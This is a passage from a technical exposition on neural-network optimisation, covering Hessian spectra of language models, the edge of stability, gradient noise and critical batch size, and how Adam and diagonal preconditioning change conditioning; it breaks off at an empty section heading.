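Language models have far more data and far more classes than these classifiers. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the spectrum of an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters and found extremely large negative eigenvalues. They used ten Lanczos steps, which is enough to estimate the extreme eigenvalues but little of the rest of the spectrum. They call the result only indicative because they don't know what data the model was trained on.

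In July 2026, Meterez and colleagues published more detailed spectra of a smaller model, a transformer with 150 million parameters, or 168 million counting the layers that read and write tokens (word fragments). They trained it with Adam on 3 billion tokens of web text, using batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, and measured spectra 10%, 50% and 100% of the way through training. For each checkpoint they ran 1,200 Lanczos steps on H and on G, with and without Adam's rescaling, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. They computed the matrix-vector products on 10 million tokens, and a comparison with 100 million showed no significant difference.

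At the two smaller batch sizes, the spectrum after Adam's rescaling splits into a head and a tail at around the 8,192nd eigenvalue. The model's vocabulary also has 8,192 tokens, and each token is a class in next-token prediction. The head's eigenvectors lie largely in the unembedding layer, which turns the model's internal activations into a score for each token. The head therefore looks like the language-model version of the outliers in image classifiers. At a batch size of 1,024, the head disappears. Meterez and colleagues suggest that Adam can cancel this part of the curvature completely when its gradient estimates are accurate, but only partly when they are noisy.

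The tail follows a power law, with the ith eigenvalue roughly proportional to i^−α, where α is about 0.96 for G and 0.65 for H. For G, an eigenvalue ten times further down the list is about nine times smaller. The measured range has no gap, so it has no natural cutoff for choosing a smallest eigenvalue. The counting argument doesn't lead to a cutoff either, because 10 million tokens with 8,192 possible labels each are more than enough to give every parameter some curvature.

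The tail had almost the same shape at every batch size, with and without Adam's rescaling, and only its overall height changed. The match was closest for G, between about the 100,000th and the 10 millionth eigenvalue. Any benefit of Adam's rescaling therefore doesn't come from making this tail less uneven. The tail's eigenvectors are spread over all the layers roughly in proportion to their number of parameters. The shape of a spectrum also decides whether Muon, a newer optimiser that works on whole weight matrices, beats gradient descent.

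H had negative eigenvalues at every batch size. After Adam's rescaling, they were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 and considerably larger at 1,024. Their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in the input layers of the feed-forward blocks. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the largest negative eigenvalues owe their size to the rescaling, because some units are almost never active. Such a unit's gradient is nearly always zero, so Adam's estimate of the gradient's typical size becomes very small, and dividing by that estimate inflates whatever curvature is left.

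### Where the gradient and the loss lie

In 2018 Guy Gur-Ari and colleagues reported that a classifier's gradient lies mostly along the few steepest eigenvectors of the Hessian, and concluded that gradient descent happens in a tiny subspace. Song and colleagues disputed this in 2025, showing that the loss fell because of movement in the rest of the space, even though the gradient pointed mainly along those eigenvectors.

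The mostly flat problem shows how both observations can be true. With η = 0.02, exactly at the stability limit, the steep mode changes sign at every step and never shrinks. At least 99% of the gradient's squared length stays in that mode throughout the run, while the entire decrease in the loss comes from the other 99 modes.

AliAhmad and Shukla tried a compromise on small networks that learn to solve differential equations, whose Hessians are very ill-conditioned. At each step they ranked the eigenvectors by their share of the gradient's squared length, kept the smallest set whose combined share reached a chosen threshold, and moved only along those. With a line search, this matched ordinary training on four standard equations. They conclude that a small set of directions is enough if it is chosen again at every step. But the size of the set depends on the problem. In the mostly flat problem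 with η = 0.01, a threshold of 99% selects only the steep mode at the first step and all 99 flat modes at every later step.

Meterez and colleagues measured the distribution of loss across modes directly, by starting Lanczos from the gradient. In a quadratic model, mode i contributes gᵢ²/(2λᵢ) to the loss, and this contribution fell as i^−β in the part of the tail they could resolve. β was only 0.1 to 0.2 for G, and 0.3 to 0.6 for H. They computed both after Adam's rescaling, so these are the modes relevant to Adam.

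These numbers mean that the loss is spread over a huge number of modes. If α = 0.96 and β = 0.15 held for all 168 million eigenvalues, the steepest 1% of modes would hold about 90% of the gradient's squared length but only 2% of the remaining loss. Theoretical work on power laws commonly assumes β > 1. At β = 1.5, the same 1% of modes would hold over 99.9% of the loss, and the flat modes could be ignored. The 2% is an extrapolation, because the measured tail doesn't reach the flattest modes, but moderate errors in β would not close the gap between 2% and 99.9%.

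A small β makes the flat modes matter, but it doesn't show that they set the speed of training. In nearly all the best-tuned runs, the gap to the final loss shrank roughly as one over the number of tokens, the pattern Meterez and colleagues expect when gradient noise dominates.

### How long a quadratic predicts real training

This analysis treats the loss around a checkpoint as a quadratic. Meterez and colleagues tested how long that remains accurate. They saved the model after every 10% of training, replaced the loss with an approximation around each saved model, and trained on the approximation for another 10% of the run. They kept Adam's internal state and the learning-rate schedule from the real run, then evaluated the resulting parameters on the true loss.

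They used two approximations. The linearised network replaces the model's outputs with their first-order Taylor approximation but keeps the cross-entropy loss. The full quadratic also replaces the loss with its second-order approximation, whose curvature matrix is G. The table gives the percentage of the training run for which each approximation predicted the fall in the loss to within 10%. The maximum is 10%, because each test lasted 10% of the run.

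| Batch size | Approximation | From 10% | From 50% | From 70% | From 80% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linearised network | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Full quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 64 | Linearised network | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 64 | Full quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | Linearised network | 0.3 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
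| 1,024 | Full quadratic | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

Late in training, a quadratic with a fixed curvature matrix predicts real training over hundreds of millions of tokens. In the first half of training, it usually fails almost at once. The linearised network also fails quickly there, so the main cause is that the network's response to its parameters changes as it learns. In the middle and later stages, the linearised network often stays accurate for much longer than the quadratic, because the cross-entropy loss is not a parabola.

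The quadratic approximation worked well late in training partly because the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak by the end of these runs. Late steps therefore moved the parameters less, which made a local approximation more accurate. In runs with a constant learning rate, the quadratic tracked the real loss very poorly. Meterez and colleagues suspect that this is connected to how close those runs stay to the largest stable learning rate, which they tested separately. They studied only one model size, one architecture and one optimiser.

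Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, are more sceptical. They identify a way in which quadratic approximations of language-model training fail at any learning rate. Their local problem uses the Hessian with an added penalty that raises the negative eigenvalues to zero, whereas Meterez and colleagues drop R and keep G. Both teams had to remove negative curvature before the quadratic was usable, which suggests that the plain second-order Taylor approximation is a poor model over long stretches, even if G is a good one.

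The length of these windows matters as much to the theory of κ as their accuracy. At a batch size of 1,024, the whole run takes about 2,900 steps, so a window of 10% is under 300. Over 286 steps of gradient descent with η = 1/λmax, a mode 3,000 times flatter than the steepest keeps 91% of its displacement. Flatter modes barely move before the quadratic has to be replaced. Whether κ is 10⁵ or 10⁹ therefore makes no difference to the loss curve within the window, which depends on how much of the loss lies in modes steep enough to move.

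The Hessian, the minimum of the quadratic and the displacements all change from one window to the next, so no single κ covers the run. Zhao and colleagues propose a bound that multiplies a separate factor 1 − ημ for each step, with μ measured at the current parameters. The bound is informative if μ changes slowly. In a linear network with three layers, κ(G) stayed between 6 and 12 over 5,000 epochs, and in the language model the spectra changed little between the middle and the end of training. The spectrum is not this stable early in training, so the condition number at any one point then is a poor guide to the number of steps remaining.

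## Learning-rate limits and gradient noise in real training

On a fixed quadratic, the curvature limits the learning rate, but in a real network the curvature also changes in response to the learning rate. The gradient from a small batch is also noisy, and this noise can limit the learning rate to well below what the curvature allows.

### When a step fails to lower the loss

Putting the gradient descent step v = −ηg into the second-order Taylor approximation gives

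L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − ηgᵀg + ½η²gᵀHg

The slope term lowers the loss, and the curvature term raises it if the loss curves upwards along g. In that case the step lowers the loss only if

η < 2gᵀg / gᵀHg

This limit is twice the exact line search step, and it is close to 2/λmax when the gradient points mostly along the steepest eigenvector.

Textbooks use this formula to explain why training stalls. In the valley ½(x² + 100y²), η = 0.0199 is just inside the limit. From the point (1, 1), the slope term alone would lower the loss by 199, but the curvature term adds back 198, so the loss only falls from 50.5 to 49.5. The gradient stays almost as large because the step lands nearly as high on the opposite wall. Lowering η brings θ down the wall quickly but makes progress along the floor even slower.

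The formula limits η for only one step, so staying below the limit doesn't guarantee stability. At (1, 0.001) the gradient points mostly along the floor, and the limit on η is about 1.01. A step with η = 0.5 cuts the loss from 0.50 to 0.25 but makes y 49 times as large. A second step with the same η raises the loss to 288.

The formula is only approximate when the curvature changes during the step. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, makes it exact by averaging the curvature along the step, with the most weight at the start and none at the end. The loss falls if and only if this average is below 2/η.

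### The edge of stability

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when they trained neural networks by gradient descent on the whole training set with a fixed learning rate η, the sharpness rose until it reached about 2/η and then hovered there. For example, when Litman trained a three-layer image classifier with η = 0.5, the sharpness levelled off near 4. Cohen and colleagues called the rise "progressive sharpening" and the regime after it the "edge of stability". In that regime, the loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods.

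The fixed-quadratic theory treats λmax, and so the condition number, as given. In a run that reaches the edge of stability (λmax ≈ 2/η), both depend partly on the learning rate. Halving η gives no lasting safety margin, because λmax then rises to about twice its previous level. Meanwhile, error along the flat directions shrinks half as fast.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, tried to separate the effect of the network from that of the optimiser. They trained a small image classifier from the same starting point using ten variants of gradient descent with different kinds of momentum, and with learning rates from 10⁻⁷ upwards. To compare the optimisers fairly, they multiplied each learning rate by the total weight the optimiser eventually gives to a gradient, which is 1/(1 − β) for heavy-ball momentum.

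At low learning rates, the final sharpness was below its starting value and almost identical for all ten optimisers. At medium learning rates, progressive sharpening began, but the curves still overlapped. The curves separated only at high learning rates, where the sharpness was inversely proportional to η at a level that depended on the optimiser. This suggests that the network and the data drive the sharpening and the optimiser determines where it stops. The runs used batches of 4,096 images, large enough that gradient noise mattered little.

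Momentum changes the level because it changes the stability limit. With heavy-ball momentum, a mode is stable up to ηλ = 2(1 + β), which is 3.8 at β = 0.9. Adam multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β before adding it to its running average, so at β = 0.9 its limit is ten times as high, or 38. *Taming Curvature* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) uses 38/η as Adam's threshold, with the sharpness measured after Adam's rescaling.

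Litman's exact formula helps to explain why the curvature ends up near 2/η. Adding it up over a run gives

Σ ‖dₖ‖²(2/η − rₖ) = 2(L(θ₀) − L(θ_K))

where dₖ is the kth step, rₖ the average curvature along it and K the number of steps. The right-hand side can't grow forever, because the loss has a minimum value. If η = 0.5, the loss has fallen by 1 in total and the squared lengths of the steps add up to 10, the average of rₖ, weighted by those squared lengths, must be 3.8. If they add up to 100, it must be 3.98. A run that keeps moving therefore has to spend most of its movement at curvatures near 2/η. The argument doesn't apply to a run whose steps shrink quickly to nothing, such as gradient descent on a quadratic with a stable η.

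### Self-stabilisation

On a quadratic, a mode with curvature above 2/η would diverge. In networks the oscillation itself lowers the curvature, which Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee named self-stabilisation. A simplified form of an example in Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, shows how this works:

f(x, y) = ½yx² − εy

Here ε is a small positive number. The curvature across the valley is y, and the floor slopes gently down towards larger y, so going downhill makes the valley sharper. The gradient descent updates are

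x ← (1 − ηy)x
y ← y + η(ε − ½x²)

While x is tiny, y rises by about ηε per step, which is progressive sharpening. Once y passes 2/η, x changes sign and grows at every step. When x² exceeds 2ε, y starts to fall and the valley floor gets flatter again. This continues until y is back below 2/η and x shrinks. With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, the two effects balance at y = 6.67 and x = ±0.14, where x keeps jumping from one wall to the other and y stays constant. Berthier's full example has two extra terms, one that damps the swings around this balance and one that prevents x from staying at exactly zero, where no oscillation could start.

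The same feedback appears in the general Taylor expansion, which Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, takes one term further. Suppose θ jumps back and forth between w + au and w − au, where u is the steepest direction, a the size of the oscillation and w the point midway. Averaging the gradients at the two ends gives

∇L(w) + ½a²∇(uᵀH(w)u)

up to terms of order a⁴. The terms proportional to a cancel because they have opposite signs. What remains is the gradient of the loss plus a penalty on the curvature along u, which grows with the square of the oscillation. The midpoint therefore drifts towards flatter regions, and faster when the oscillation is larger.

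### The central flow

The path of gradient descent at the edge is too jagged to follow with a smooth curve, but its running average is much smoother. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues proposed an equation for that average, the central flow. With a single eigenvalue at the limit, it reads

dw/dt = −η(∇L(w) + ½a²∇λmax(w))

Here a² is the mean squared size of the oscillation. It is zero while the sharpness is below 2/η. At the edge it takes exactly the value that keeps the sharpness from rising further, which follows from setting the rate of change of λmax to zero:

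a² = −2(∇λmaxᵀ∇L)/‖∇λmax‖²

In the example above this gives a² = 2ε, the same balance as before. If following the gradient of the loss alone would lower the sharpness, no oscillation is needed, and the path leaves the edge of stability. When several eigenvalues reach 2/η at once, a covariance matrix replaces a².

The central flow is the path that infinitely small steps would take if they could never enter the region where the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In one of Berthier's examples, the valley floor is two-dimensional and its sharpness is below 2/η only inside a disc. The average path runs straight to the edge of the disc and then follows the edge downhill, which is how the loss can keep falling while the sharpness stays fixed.

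Cohen and colleagues found that the central flow closely matched the averaged path of real training for many networks, but they derived it informally. Berthier looked for a setting in which gradient descent converges to it. He assumes that the loss has the form g + εh, where g defines a valley with a flat floor and εh adds a gentle slope along it. As ε goes to zero, the motion separates into three time scales. Each jump across the valley takes one step, the oscillation grows and shrinks over on the order of 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the floor takes on the order of 1/ε steps. The drift follows the central flow. Berthier describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence, because his method doesn't bound the error. He also has to assume that the limiting path never exceeds the stability limit, and he constructs artificial examples in which it does and the central flow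 fails.

Marion's edge flow tracks the midpoint of the oscillation, its direction and its size a, which grows at a rate proportional to the sharpness minus 2/η. The sharpness therefore settles near 2/η without being constrained to. The model also reproduces the loss spikes that occur when training first reaches the edge, which the central flow averages away. The derivation leaves out higher-order interactions between the three quantities and doesn't apply to quadratics, which have no third derivative to stabilise them.

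*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, November 2026) derives both the central flow and a more detailed model, rod flow, from Litman's function of two successive points. It also extends both to heavy-ball momentum and Adam, and the resulting models tracked real training on several small networks. All of these models assume exact gradients.

### The noise floor

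A gradient computed on a small batch equals the exact gradient plus a random error. Suppose that in a mode with curvature λ this error has mean zero and variance σ², and is independent from step to step. The displacement c then follows

c ← (1 − ηλ)c − η · error

Each step multiplies the average of c² by (1 − ηλ)² and adds η²σ². These balance when the average of c² is ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ)), so the average loss in the mode settles at

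½λ · ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ)) = ησ²/(2(2 − ηλ))

This noise floor is about ησ²/4 for modes far below the stability limit, regardless of their curvature, and grows without bound as ηλ approaches 2.

A smaller learning rate lowers the noise floor but slows progress in the flat modes. Take two modes with curvatures 1 and 100, each with σ² = 1. With η = 0.01, their floors add up to 0.0075, and the flat mode takes 263 steps to shrink from a displacement of 1 to the level of its floor. With η = 0.001, the total is 0.0005, about 15 times lower, but the flat mode needs about 3,800 steps to reach its floor.

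Lowering the learning rate during training avoids much of this conflict. A large η first makes progress along the flat modes, and a small η then reduces the noise. *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors* (LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter) describes a switch from "getting near the minimum" to "wobbling around" as a reason to lower η in long runs. Averaging the parameters over many late steps also helps, because much of the wobble cancels.

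### Batch size and conditioning

Averaging the gradient over B independent examples divides σ² by B but does not change the curvature. Suppose the variance per example is 100 in both modes of the same problem, and the total noise floor may not exceed 0.01. The table shows the largest η allowed and the number of steps the flat mode then needs to shrink tenfold. In the last row, η is the best fixed learning rate for exact gradients, because a higher one would slow the steep mode.

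| Batch size | η | Steps | Examples used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 11,570 | 11,570 |
| 10 | 0.0019 | 1,211 | 12,110 |
| 100 | 0.0117 | 196 | 19,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.0190 | 120 | 120,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0198 | 115 | 1,150,000 |

Going from 1 to 10 examples per batch cuts the number of steps almost tenfold and uses hardly any more data. Beyond about 100, larger batches barely reduce the number of steps, because the learning rate has reached the stability limit. This threshold is called the critical batch size. Gradient noise sets the learning rate in small-batch training, and the condition number sets it in large-batch training.

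Momentum, too, needs large batches to help, because it adds up the noise of past gradients. Without that noise, it would cut the last row from 115 steps to about 12. *Accelerated Convergence of Stochastic Heavy Ball Method Under Anisotropic Gradient Noise* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that for some quadratics, plain gradient descent needs at least (κ/8) ln(C/2) steps to cut the loss gap by a factor of C, whatever the batch size and with any schedule of learning rates up to 2/λmax. At κ = 10,000 and C = 1,000, this is almost 7,800 steps. The paper also proves that heavy-ball momentum with a learning rate that drops in stages reduces the dependence on κ to √κ, up to logarithmic factors, and still averages out the noise nearly as well as any method can.

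In *Trajectory of Mini-Batch Momentum*, Lee, Cheng and colleagues worked out how large the batch must be for momentum to speed up least squares with many random examples and features. Let κ̄ be the average eigenvalue divided by the smallest. Momentum reaches its full √κ speed-up when the batch contains more than about κ̄/√κ of the training set. Below that, it is no faster than plain gradient descent, up to a constant factor. If κ = 10,000 and κ̄ = 10, about a tenth of the data is enough. Momentum is therefore useful at smaller batches when a few eigenvalues are large but the average is low.

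Preconditioning has a similar drawback. Dividing the step in each mode by its curvature makes all the modes shrink equally fast, but it also amplifies the noise in the flat ones. The noise floor becomes ησ²/(2λ(2 − η)), which for the same σ² is 100 times as high at λ = 0.01 as at λ = 1. If σ² is proportional to λ, as Pan and colleagues assume, the floor is the same in every mode.

This model, in which independent modes each have their own curvature and noise, is called the noisy quadratic model. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared its predictions with large-scale experiments. As the model predicts, Adam and K-FAC, an approximate second-order method, kept benefiting from larger batches well after gradient descent with momentum had stopped.

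Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, prove that changing the batch size can reverse the ranking of gradient descent and Newton's method, which divides each step by the curvature. They construct quadratics with one flat, noisy mode and one steep, noiseless mode. On these quadratics, gradient descent wins with one example per batch and Newton's method wins with the whole data budget in one batch, even when each method uses its best possible learning rate and momentum.

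They also found reversals in language models trained on 1.7 billion tokens, where they retuned five optimisers at every batch size. SOAP had the lowest loss from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch. At 2 million, Shampoo was best and SOAP came third. Both precondition by rescaling whole weight matrices, so whether an optimiser uses preconditioning doesn't explain the reversal.

A separate experiment tested more directly where the extra loss from a large batch comes from. Dang and colleagues took checkpoints from a run with Muon at 128,000 tokens per batch, raised the batch size 16-fold and the learning rate fourfold, and trained for another 8% of the run. The loss was higher than in the small-batch run. They then repeated the large-batch training but kept the small-batch updates in the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions. For checkpoints in the first three quarters of the run, this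 removed 35% to 59.5% of the gap in loss. Keeping the small-batch updates in 768 random directions instead changed the gap by at most 3%.

That fits the view that sharp directions limit large-batch training. But the experiment measures only the loss shortly after the switch, and the effect disappeared once the learning rate had decayed. It also doesn't show whether the sharp directions worsened the loss so much because they were close to instability or because the fourfold learning rate was wrong for them in some other way.

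### When the curvature is noisy too

So far the noise has only added random errors to the gradient, which raises the floor but doesn't change the stability limit. In real training each batch also has its own Hessian. Suppose the curvature in a mode averages λ over the examples and has variance s² between them. A step then multiplies the average of c² by

(1 − ηλ)² + η²s²/B

This is less than 1 only if

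η < 2λ/(λ² + s²/B)

With λ = 1 and s² = 9, the learning-rate limit is 0.2 for single examples, 1.05 for batches of 10 and 1.98 for batches of 1,000. It approaches the usual 2/λ as the batch size B grows. When B is small, the limit is roughly proportional to B, so halving the batch at the same η can make a stable run diverge. Meterez and colleagues describe a run at this noise-driven limit as being at the stochastic edge of stability.

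The average of c² can be misleading, because a few extreme runs may dominate it. Meterez and colleagues give the example of a step that multiplies c by 0 or by −2 with equal probability. The average of c² then doubles at every step, but c is almost certain to reach zero soon and stay there.

### Stability tests on language models

Alongside their July 2026 spectra, Meterez and colleagues tested how close their 150-million-parameter language model trains to these limits. At the same checkpoints, which come from runs with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, they replaced the loss with its Gauss-Newton quadratic, froze Adam's rescaling and continued for another 10% of the token budget. They did this with η and B each multiplied by ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4, in every combination except those that would shrink the single-sequence batch, and with ten random data orderings. They counted a run as divergent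 if its loss reached 100. They also removed the 1% most extreme sequences, because rare tokens otherwise caused a single huge spike at nearly every setting.

Halving the learning rate at the original batch size always made the quadratic stable, and most runs were within a factor of two of the limit. At batch sizes of 1 and 64 sequences, the stability boundary ran diagonally through the grid, so a higher learning rate needed a larger batch, as expected when noise sets the limit. At 1,024 it was flat, so larger batches no longer helped, as expected when 2/λmax sets the limit. In some cases, halving both η and B made a stable run diverge. That can't happen if the average of c² stays bounded, so some of the runs were probably stable only in the weaker sense that typical paths don't diverge.

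Cai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for large batches in concurrent work. The October 2026 version of their paper covers models with 43 million to 787 million parameters, though Meterez and colleagues say the work goes up to 1.7 billion. Cai and colleagues simulated training on their local quadratic at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs. In one example, the simulation was stable at the actual learning rate but diverged at a rate 20% higher.

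They also varied the batch size and the learning rate. Training reached the edge only above a certain batch size, and on five datasets this threshold tended to be higher where the critical batch size was higher. When they cut the learning rate, runs left the edge. After a small cut, the limit could fall back to the new learning rate, but after a large cut it stayed well above that rate for the rest of training. With a peak learning rate far above the best one, the limit was about a tenth of the rate in use. Training continued but ended with a higher loss.

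Cai and colleagues found no edge of stability at small batch sizes, but Meterez and colleagues object that those simulations ran for at most 50 steps, whatever the batch size. An instability that grows by 0.1% per step adds only 5% to the displacement in 50 steps but multiplies it by about 22,000 in 10,000 steps. Meterez and colleagues ran their simulations for almost 300,000 steps at one sequence per batch. Cai and colleagues also changed only the learning rate, so they couldn't separate a limit due to noise from one due to the average curvature. The longer simulations are better evidence that small-batch training is near a limit too, but they cover only one model size and one optimiser.

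### Warm-up

Most large training runs begin with warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first few percent of steps. Self-stabilisation may explain why a sudden start is dangerous. If η is 1% above the limit for the steepest mode, the oscillation grows by 2% per step, which leaves the network time to move to a flatter region. If η is twice the limit, the oscillation triples at every step and is almost 20,000 times as large after nine steps.

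Ramasinghe and colleagues reduced the compute needed to measure sharpness enough to track it during warm-up in transformers with billions of parameters. They use the usual repeated Hessian-vector products, but start from the previous step's direction of highest curvature instead of a random one. That direction changes slowly, so fewer than five products per step are enough. Spikes in the loss coincided with surges in the sharpness measured after Adam's rescaling. These surges came mostly during warm-up, and the sharpness was higher in deeper networks.

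Adam's stability limit of 38/η is lowest when the learning rate η peaks, so Ramasinghe and colleagues also warm up the network's depth. They start with some layers switched off, so that these pass their input on unchanged, and switch them on gradually as the learning rate comes back down. In their experiments, this reduced instabilities more than existing techniques did and widened the range of usable learning rates without slowing convergence. The evidence linking depth to sharpness comes mainly from these measurements. The theoretical argument gives only an upper bound that grows with depth, and residual connections and normalisation can keep the actual sharpness well below it.

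## Rescaling each parameter with preconditioning and Adam

With a single learning rate, the steepest direction limits how large the rate can be, which slows progress in flatter directions. One remedy is to give each parameter its own learning rate, which Adam and similar optimisers do automatically. How much this helps depends on whether the steep and flat directions line up with individual parameters, and on how well the size of each parameter's gradient indicates its curvature.

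### Gradient descent in stretched coordinates

Stretching the coordinates changes the path of gradient descent, although rotating them does not. In the narrow valley ½(x² + 100y²), replacing y with z = 10y turns the loss into ½(x² + z²), a round bowl, where gradient descent with η = 1 reaches the minimum in one step from any starting point. Along the rescaled axis, at x = y = 1, the change of units reduces the slope from 100 to 10 but increases the distance to the minimum from 1 to 10. Because a gradient step is proportional to the slope, the step gets shorter even though the distance to the minimum gets longer.

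A preconditioner has the same effect without changing the parameters. Let P be a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, and define new coordinates φ = P^(1/2) θ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to φ is P^(-1/2) g, and the Hessian is P^(-1/2) H P^(-1/2). Plain gradient descent on φ is therefore

φ ← φ − ηP^(-1/2) g

Multiplying both sides by P^(-1/2) turns this back into a step in θ:

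θ ← θ − ηP⁻¹g

A step along P⁻¹g is an ordinary gradient step in stretched coordinates. All the results for quadratics still hold, with the eigenvalues of P^(-1/2) H P^(-1/2) in place of those of H. The ratio of the largest to the smallest, called the effective condition number, replaces κ in the error factor (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). If P lowers the condition number from 10,000 to 100, the worst-case number of steps falls from 69,078 to 691.

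Choosing P = H makes the effective condition number 1 on any quadratic, but this is Newton's method and needs the whole Hessian. A diagonal P has only one number per parameter and gives parameter i the learning rate η/Pᵢᵢ.

### What a diagonal preconditioner can fix

The obvious choice for a diagonal P is the diagonal of the Hessian. Numerical analysts call this Jacobi preconditioning. In the valley ½(x² + 100y²), it divides the gradient by 1 along x and by 100 along y. The effective Hessian becomes the identity matrix, so κ falls from 100 to 1.

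When the same valley is rotated by 45 degrees, both diagonal entries of the Hessian are 50.5. Dividing by them shrinks both eigenvalues by the same factor, so κ stays at 100. No other diagonal P gives a lower κ, because the steep and flat directions both involve x and y equally. Giving y a learning rate 100 times that of x raises κ to about 2,600.

In a linear model, a diagonal P can therefore correct for features in different units, but not for correlations between features.

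In 1969 A. van der Sluis proved that dividing by the diagonal gives a condition number at most m times the smallest that any diagonal P can achieve, where m is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of H. For a dense Hessian m is the number of parameters, so the guarantee is weak for large networks. Jambulapati, Li and colleagues proved in *Fast and Near-Optimal Diagonal Preconditioning* (2020) that the condition number is also at most the square of the smallest achievable one, regardless of the number of parameters. So if dividing by the diagonal leaves κ at a million, no diagonal P can bring it below 1,000.

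The proof starts from the best-scaled Hessian, whose condition number is κ*. Its diagonal entries lie between its smallest and largest eigenvalues, so they differ by at most a factor of κ*. Dividing by them can therefore multiply the condition number by at most κ*.

A version of their worst-case example shows how this happens. Suppose 200 parameters form two groups of 100, with no interaction between the groups. In the first group, the curvature is 11 when all the parameters move together and 1 in the other 99 directions. In the second, it is 1 when they move together and 11 in the other 99 directions, so κ is 11. Each diagonal entry of the Hessian equals the average curvature in its group, which is 1.1 in the first and 10.9 in the second. Dividing by these entries changes the curvatures to 10 and 0.91 in the first group and 0.09 and 1.01 in the second, which raises κ to 109.

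Dividing by the diagonal can make the conditioning worse, and *Optimal Preconditioning is a Geodesically Convex Optimization Problem* (2025) gives further examples. According to *Optimal Diagonal Preconditioning* (2022), a guaranteed improvement generally requires a diagonally dominant matrix, in which the magnitude of each diagonal entry exceeds the combined magnitudes of the other entries in its row. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, can find the best diagonal, but according to Jambulapati and colleagues, general solvers take more computation than the better conditioning saves. Their algorithm comes within a factor of two of the best condition number, κ*, using on the order of (κ*)^1.5 matrix-vector products. A network's Hessian changes during training, so the diagonal would have to be recomputed repeatedly.

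### RMSprop and Adam

RMSprop and Adam build a diagonal P from gradients alone. Tijmen Tieleman and Geoffrey Hinton presented RMSprop in a 2012 lecture. For every parameter it keeps a running average v of the squared gradient and divides by the square root:

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
θ ← θ − ηg/(√v + ε)

All operations apply to each parameter separately. The small constant ε, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. With β₂ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 gradients.

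Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, adds momentum and a correction for the start of training:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
θ ← θ − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

Here m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵏ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵏ), where k is the step number. These divisions correct for m and v starting at zero. After one step with β₁ = 0.9, m is a tenth of the gradient, and dividing by 1 − 0.9 restores its full size. On that first step m̂ = g and √v̂ = |g|, so every parameter moves by almost exactly η, whatever the size of its gradient. Adam therefore behaves much like sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient.

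Without momentum, Adam is preconditioned gradient descent with √v̂ + ε on the diagonal of P. P changes slowly, so we can treat it as fixed over a short period of training and compute an effective condition number. Momentum can reduce the dependence on that number to its square root, but it does not change the number.

Close to a minimum, the steps with a fixed P shrink along with the gradient. In Adam, v shrinks too, so the ratio g/√v stays near ±1. At a constant learning rate η, Adam can therefore end up jumping back and forth around the minimum, even for a function as simple as ½θ². Lowering η makes the jumps smaller.

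### Gradient size is not curvature

Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradient. In the aligned valley ½(x² + 100y²), each gradient component is the curvature along that axis multiplied by the distance from the minimum. Suppose P contains the absolute values of the first gradient. At (1, 1) the gradient is (1, 100), which matches the curvatures, so κ falls to 1. At (1, 0.01) it is (1, 1), so the rescaling leaves κ at 100. At (1, 0.001) it is (1, 0.1), so y gets the larger learning rate although its curvature is 100 times as large, and the effective κ rises to 1,000.

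A mode aligned with a parameter has gradient λc, where λ is its curvature and c is its displacement from the minimum. Adam's rescaling divides the curvature by the gradient's magnitude, giving λ/(λ|c|) = 1/|c|. The effective condition number is then the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance from the minimum, whatever the curvatures were. Adam's rescaling is a good substitute for the Hessian's diagonal if the curvatures differ much more than the distances do.

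Noise changes this relationship. In a linear model, the gradient for one weight on one example is the prediction error multiplied by that weight's feature. If the errors are independent of the features, the mean squared gradient is the error variance times the mean squared feature, which equals λ when the features are centred and independent. So v is proportional to λ, and √v to √λ. Dividing λ by √λ leaves √λ, so a condition number of 10,000 falls only to 100. Dividing by v instead of √v would reduce it to 1, but then doubling the loss would halve every step.

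Small batches bring training closer to this noisy case, because the noise then makes up most of v. They also make v less reliable. Zhang (2026) proves in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* that Adam can diverge if β₂ is too small for the problem, but converges to the neighbourhood of a point with zero gradient if β₂ is large enough and the learning rate decays. In Zhang's experiments, smaller batches needed a larger β₂.

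### Condition numbers before and after Adam

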